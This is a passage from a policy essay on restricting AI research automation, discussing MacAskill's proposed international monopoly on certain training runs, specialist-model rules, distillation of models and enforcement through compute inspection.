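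A country that restrains its own companies may also slow its rivals. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as warning that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. ChinaTalk replies that the lead wouldn't shrink by the full length of the slowdown, because followers progress more slowly when they have less to follow. If American companies held each model back for another six months, for example, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. This argument is convincing as long as Chinese companies are behind. If they caught up, they would have to advance without American models to follow, but the American slowdown wouldn't force them to stop.

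### Restricting only the automation of AI research

Some people want to slow the use of AI for AI research, which could create a feedback loop, without restricting other uses. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note from January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes giving an international project a monopoly on certain training runs. The monopoly would cover runs that exceed a high compute threshold and aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or that can create other potentially catastrophic technologies, such as engineered germs. Companies could still train equally large models for other purposes.

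MacAskill describes two ways to do this. The first would require companies to get permission for every training run above the threshold. They would get it if they were trustworthy, accepted oversight and agreed not to improve the automation of AI research. The second would let companies train without permission but make it illegal to produce a prohibited system. The first restricts more harmless work, while the second makes it more likely that somebody builds a dangerous system before the authorities notice.

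In either version, governments would also encourage uses that help society cope with fast progress, such as forecasting, policy advice and finding agreements that benefit both sides. They could give grants and prizes, or promise to buy a system that reaches a certain standard. Such a promise creates a market for systems that customers wouldn't otherwise pay enough for, so it fits Forethought's advice about where encouragement can have a lasting effect. It would probably do little to speed up AI in general, unless developers met the standard by improving their general models.

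Another possible rule would separate kinds of AI further by stopping developers from training general systems for AI research and for long, open-ended tasks, while letting them build specialist systems for biology, mathematics or materials. Supporters can argue that a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data and practice tasks, which cost money. If developers couldn't spend that money on automating AI research, they might spend it on protein design, and medicine could advance faster for a while. Companies would also still have products to sell, so they would have less reason to cheat than under a ban on all large models.

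The benefit would depend on how well specialist models do without general training. AlphaFold is an encouraging example, but few problems suit a specialist model as well as protein folding does. A biology model that has to read papers, plan experiments and write code to analyse the results might need most of the abilities that the rule is meant to prevent. Eventually, biology would also lose the better methods that automated AI research might have found.

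Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest a milder rule in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. The government would decide in advance at what point automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would encourage them to move resources from the riskiest research into safety or into wider use of existing AI. They aren't sure even this would do more good than harm, and they put more emphasis on preparing for it, for example by giving the government more information about what happens inside AI companies.

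### Can a general model be kept away from AI research?

The main difficulty is that AI research is largely ordinary software work. An agent that can find a fault in a bank's payment system can also find one in a training program. A reader of MacAskill's note doubted that anyone could clearly define which AI can "meaningfully" do AI research. A rule based on the developer's aim would miss a company that set out to build a better programming agent and ended up with one capable of AI research. A rule covering everything that could help with AI research would also cover the bank's agent.

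MacAskill replies that fraud is illegal even though no law lists every way to commit it. Only a handful of companies could afford training runs above the threshold, so inspectors could test the models as they are trained or work inside the companies. Anyone who broke the rule would risk prison, while those who obeyed could still make large profits. This is a good answer to deliberate evasion by a large company, but it helps less with abilities nobody intended. An inspector who finds that a useful coding model is also good at AI research still has to decide whether to ban it.

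MacAskill acknowledges that others might also add a forbidden ability after training. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens of text are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model. One distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 72% for R1. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, training it on that much text takes about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. If the legal threshold were 10<sup>26</sup> operations, this run would be about 130,000 times too small to count.

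Distillation, however, requires a model to copy. If only the international project had a model that was good at AI research, and kept it private, outsiders would have to create the ability themselves, which is much more expensive. But companies have found it hard to protect the models they sell. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says that hiding its models' reasoning, along with other measures, has cut the data copiers collect by 90 to 99%, but customers can still see a model's coding actions, and anyone can check the resulting code by running it. Coding is also where Chinese companies seem to have copied most. In one set of 16 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to Chinese companies, about 13 million came from a campaign that concentrated on coding agents.

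Restricting the research instead of the model may be more practical. A bank may have an excellent coding agent, but it doesn't have tens of thousands of chips for testing new ways to train AI. AI companies spend most of their compute on such experiments, so inspectors could check how the few largest ones use their chips without inspecting the bank. The inspectors would still need access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and a company could describe an experiment on AI research as work on an ordinary product.

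If such a rule worked, it would affect the pace of AI far more than the bans on uses discussed above. On METR's central figures, a perfectly enforced ban on AI's help would cut Anthropic's current pace by 40%, from 2 times the old pace to 1.2 times. A law against fully automated research would be fairly easy to define, but it would currently leave most of the speedup in place because AI still mostly assists human researchers. To remove most of the speedup, the law would have to ban the people who build AI from using ordinary coding assistants.
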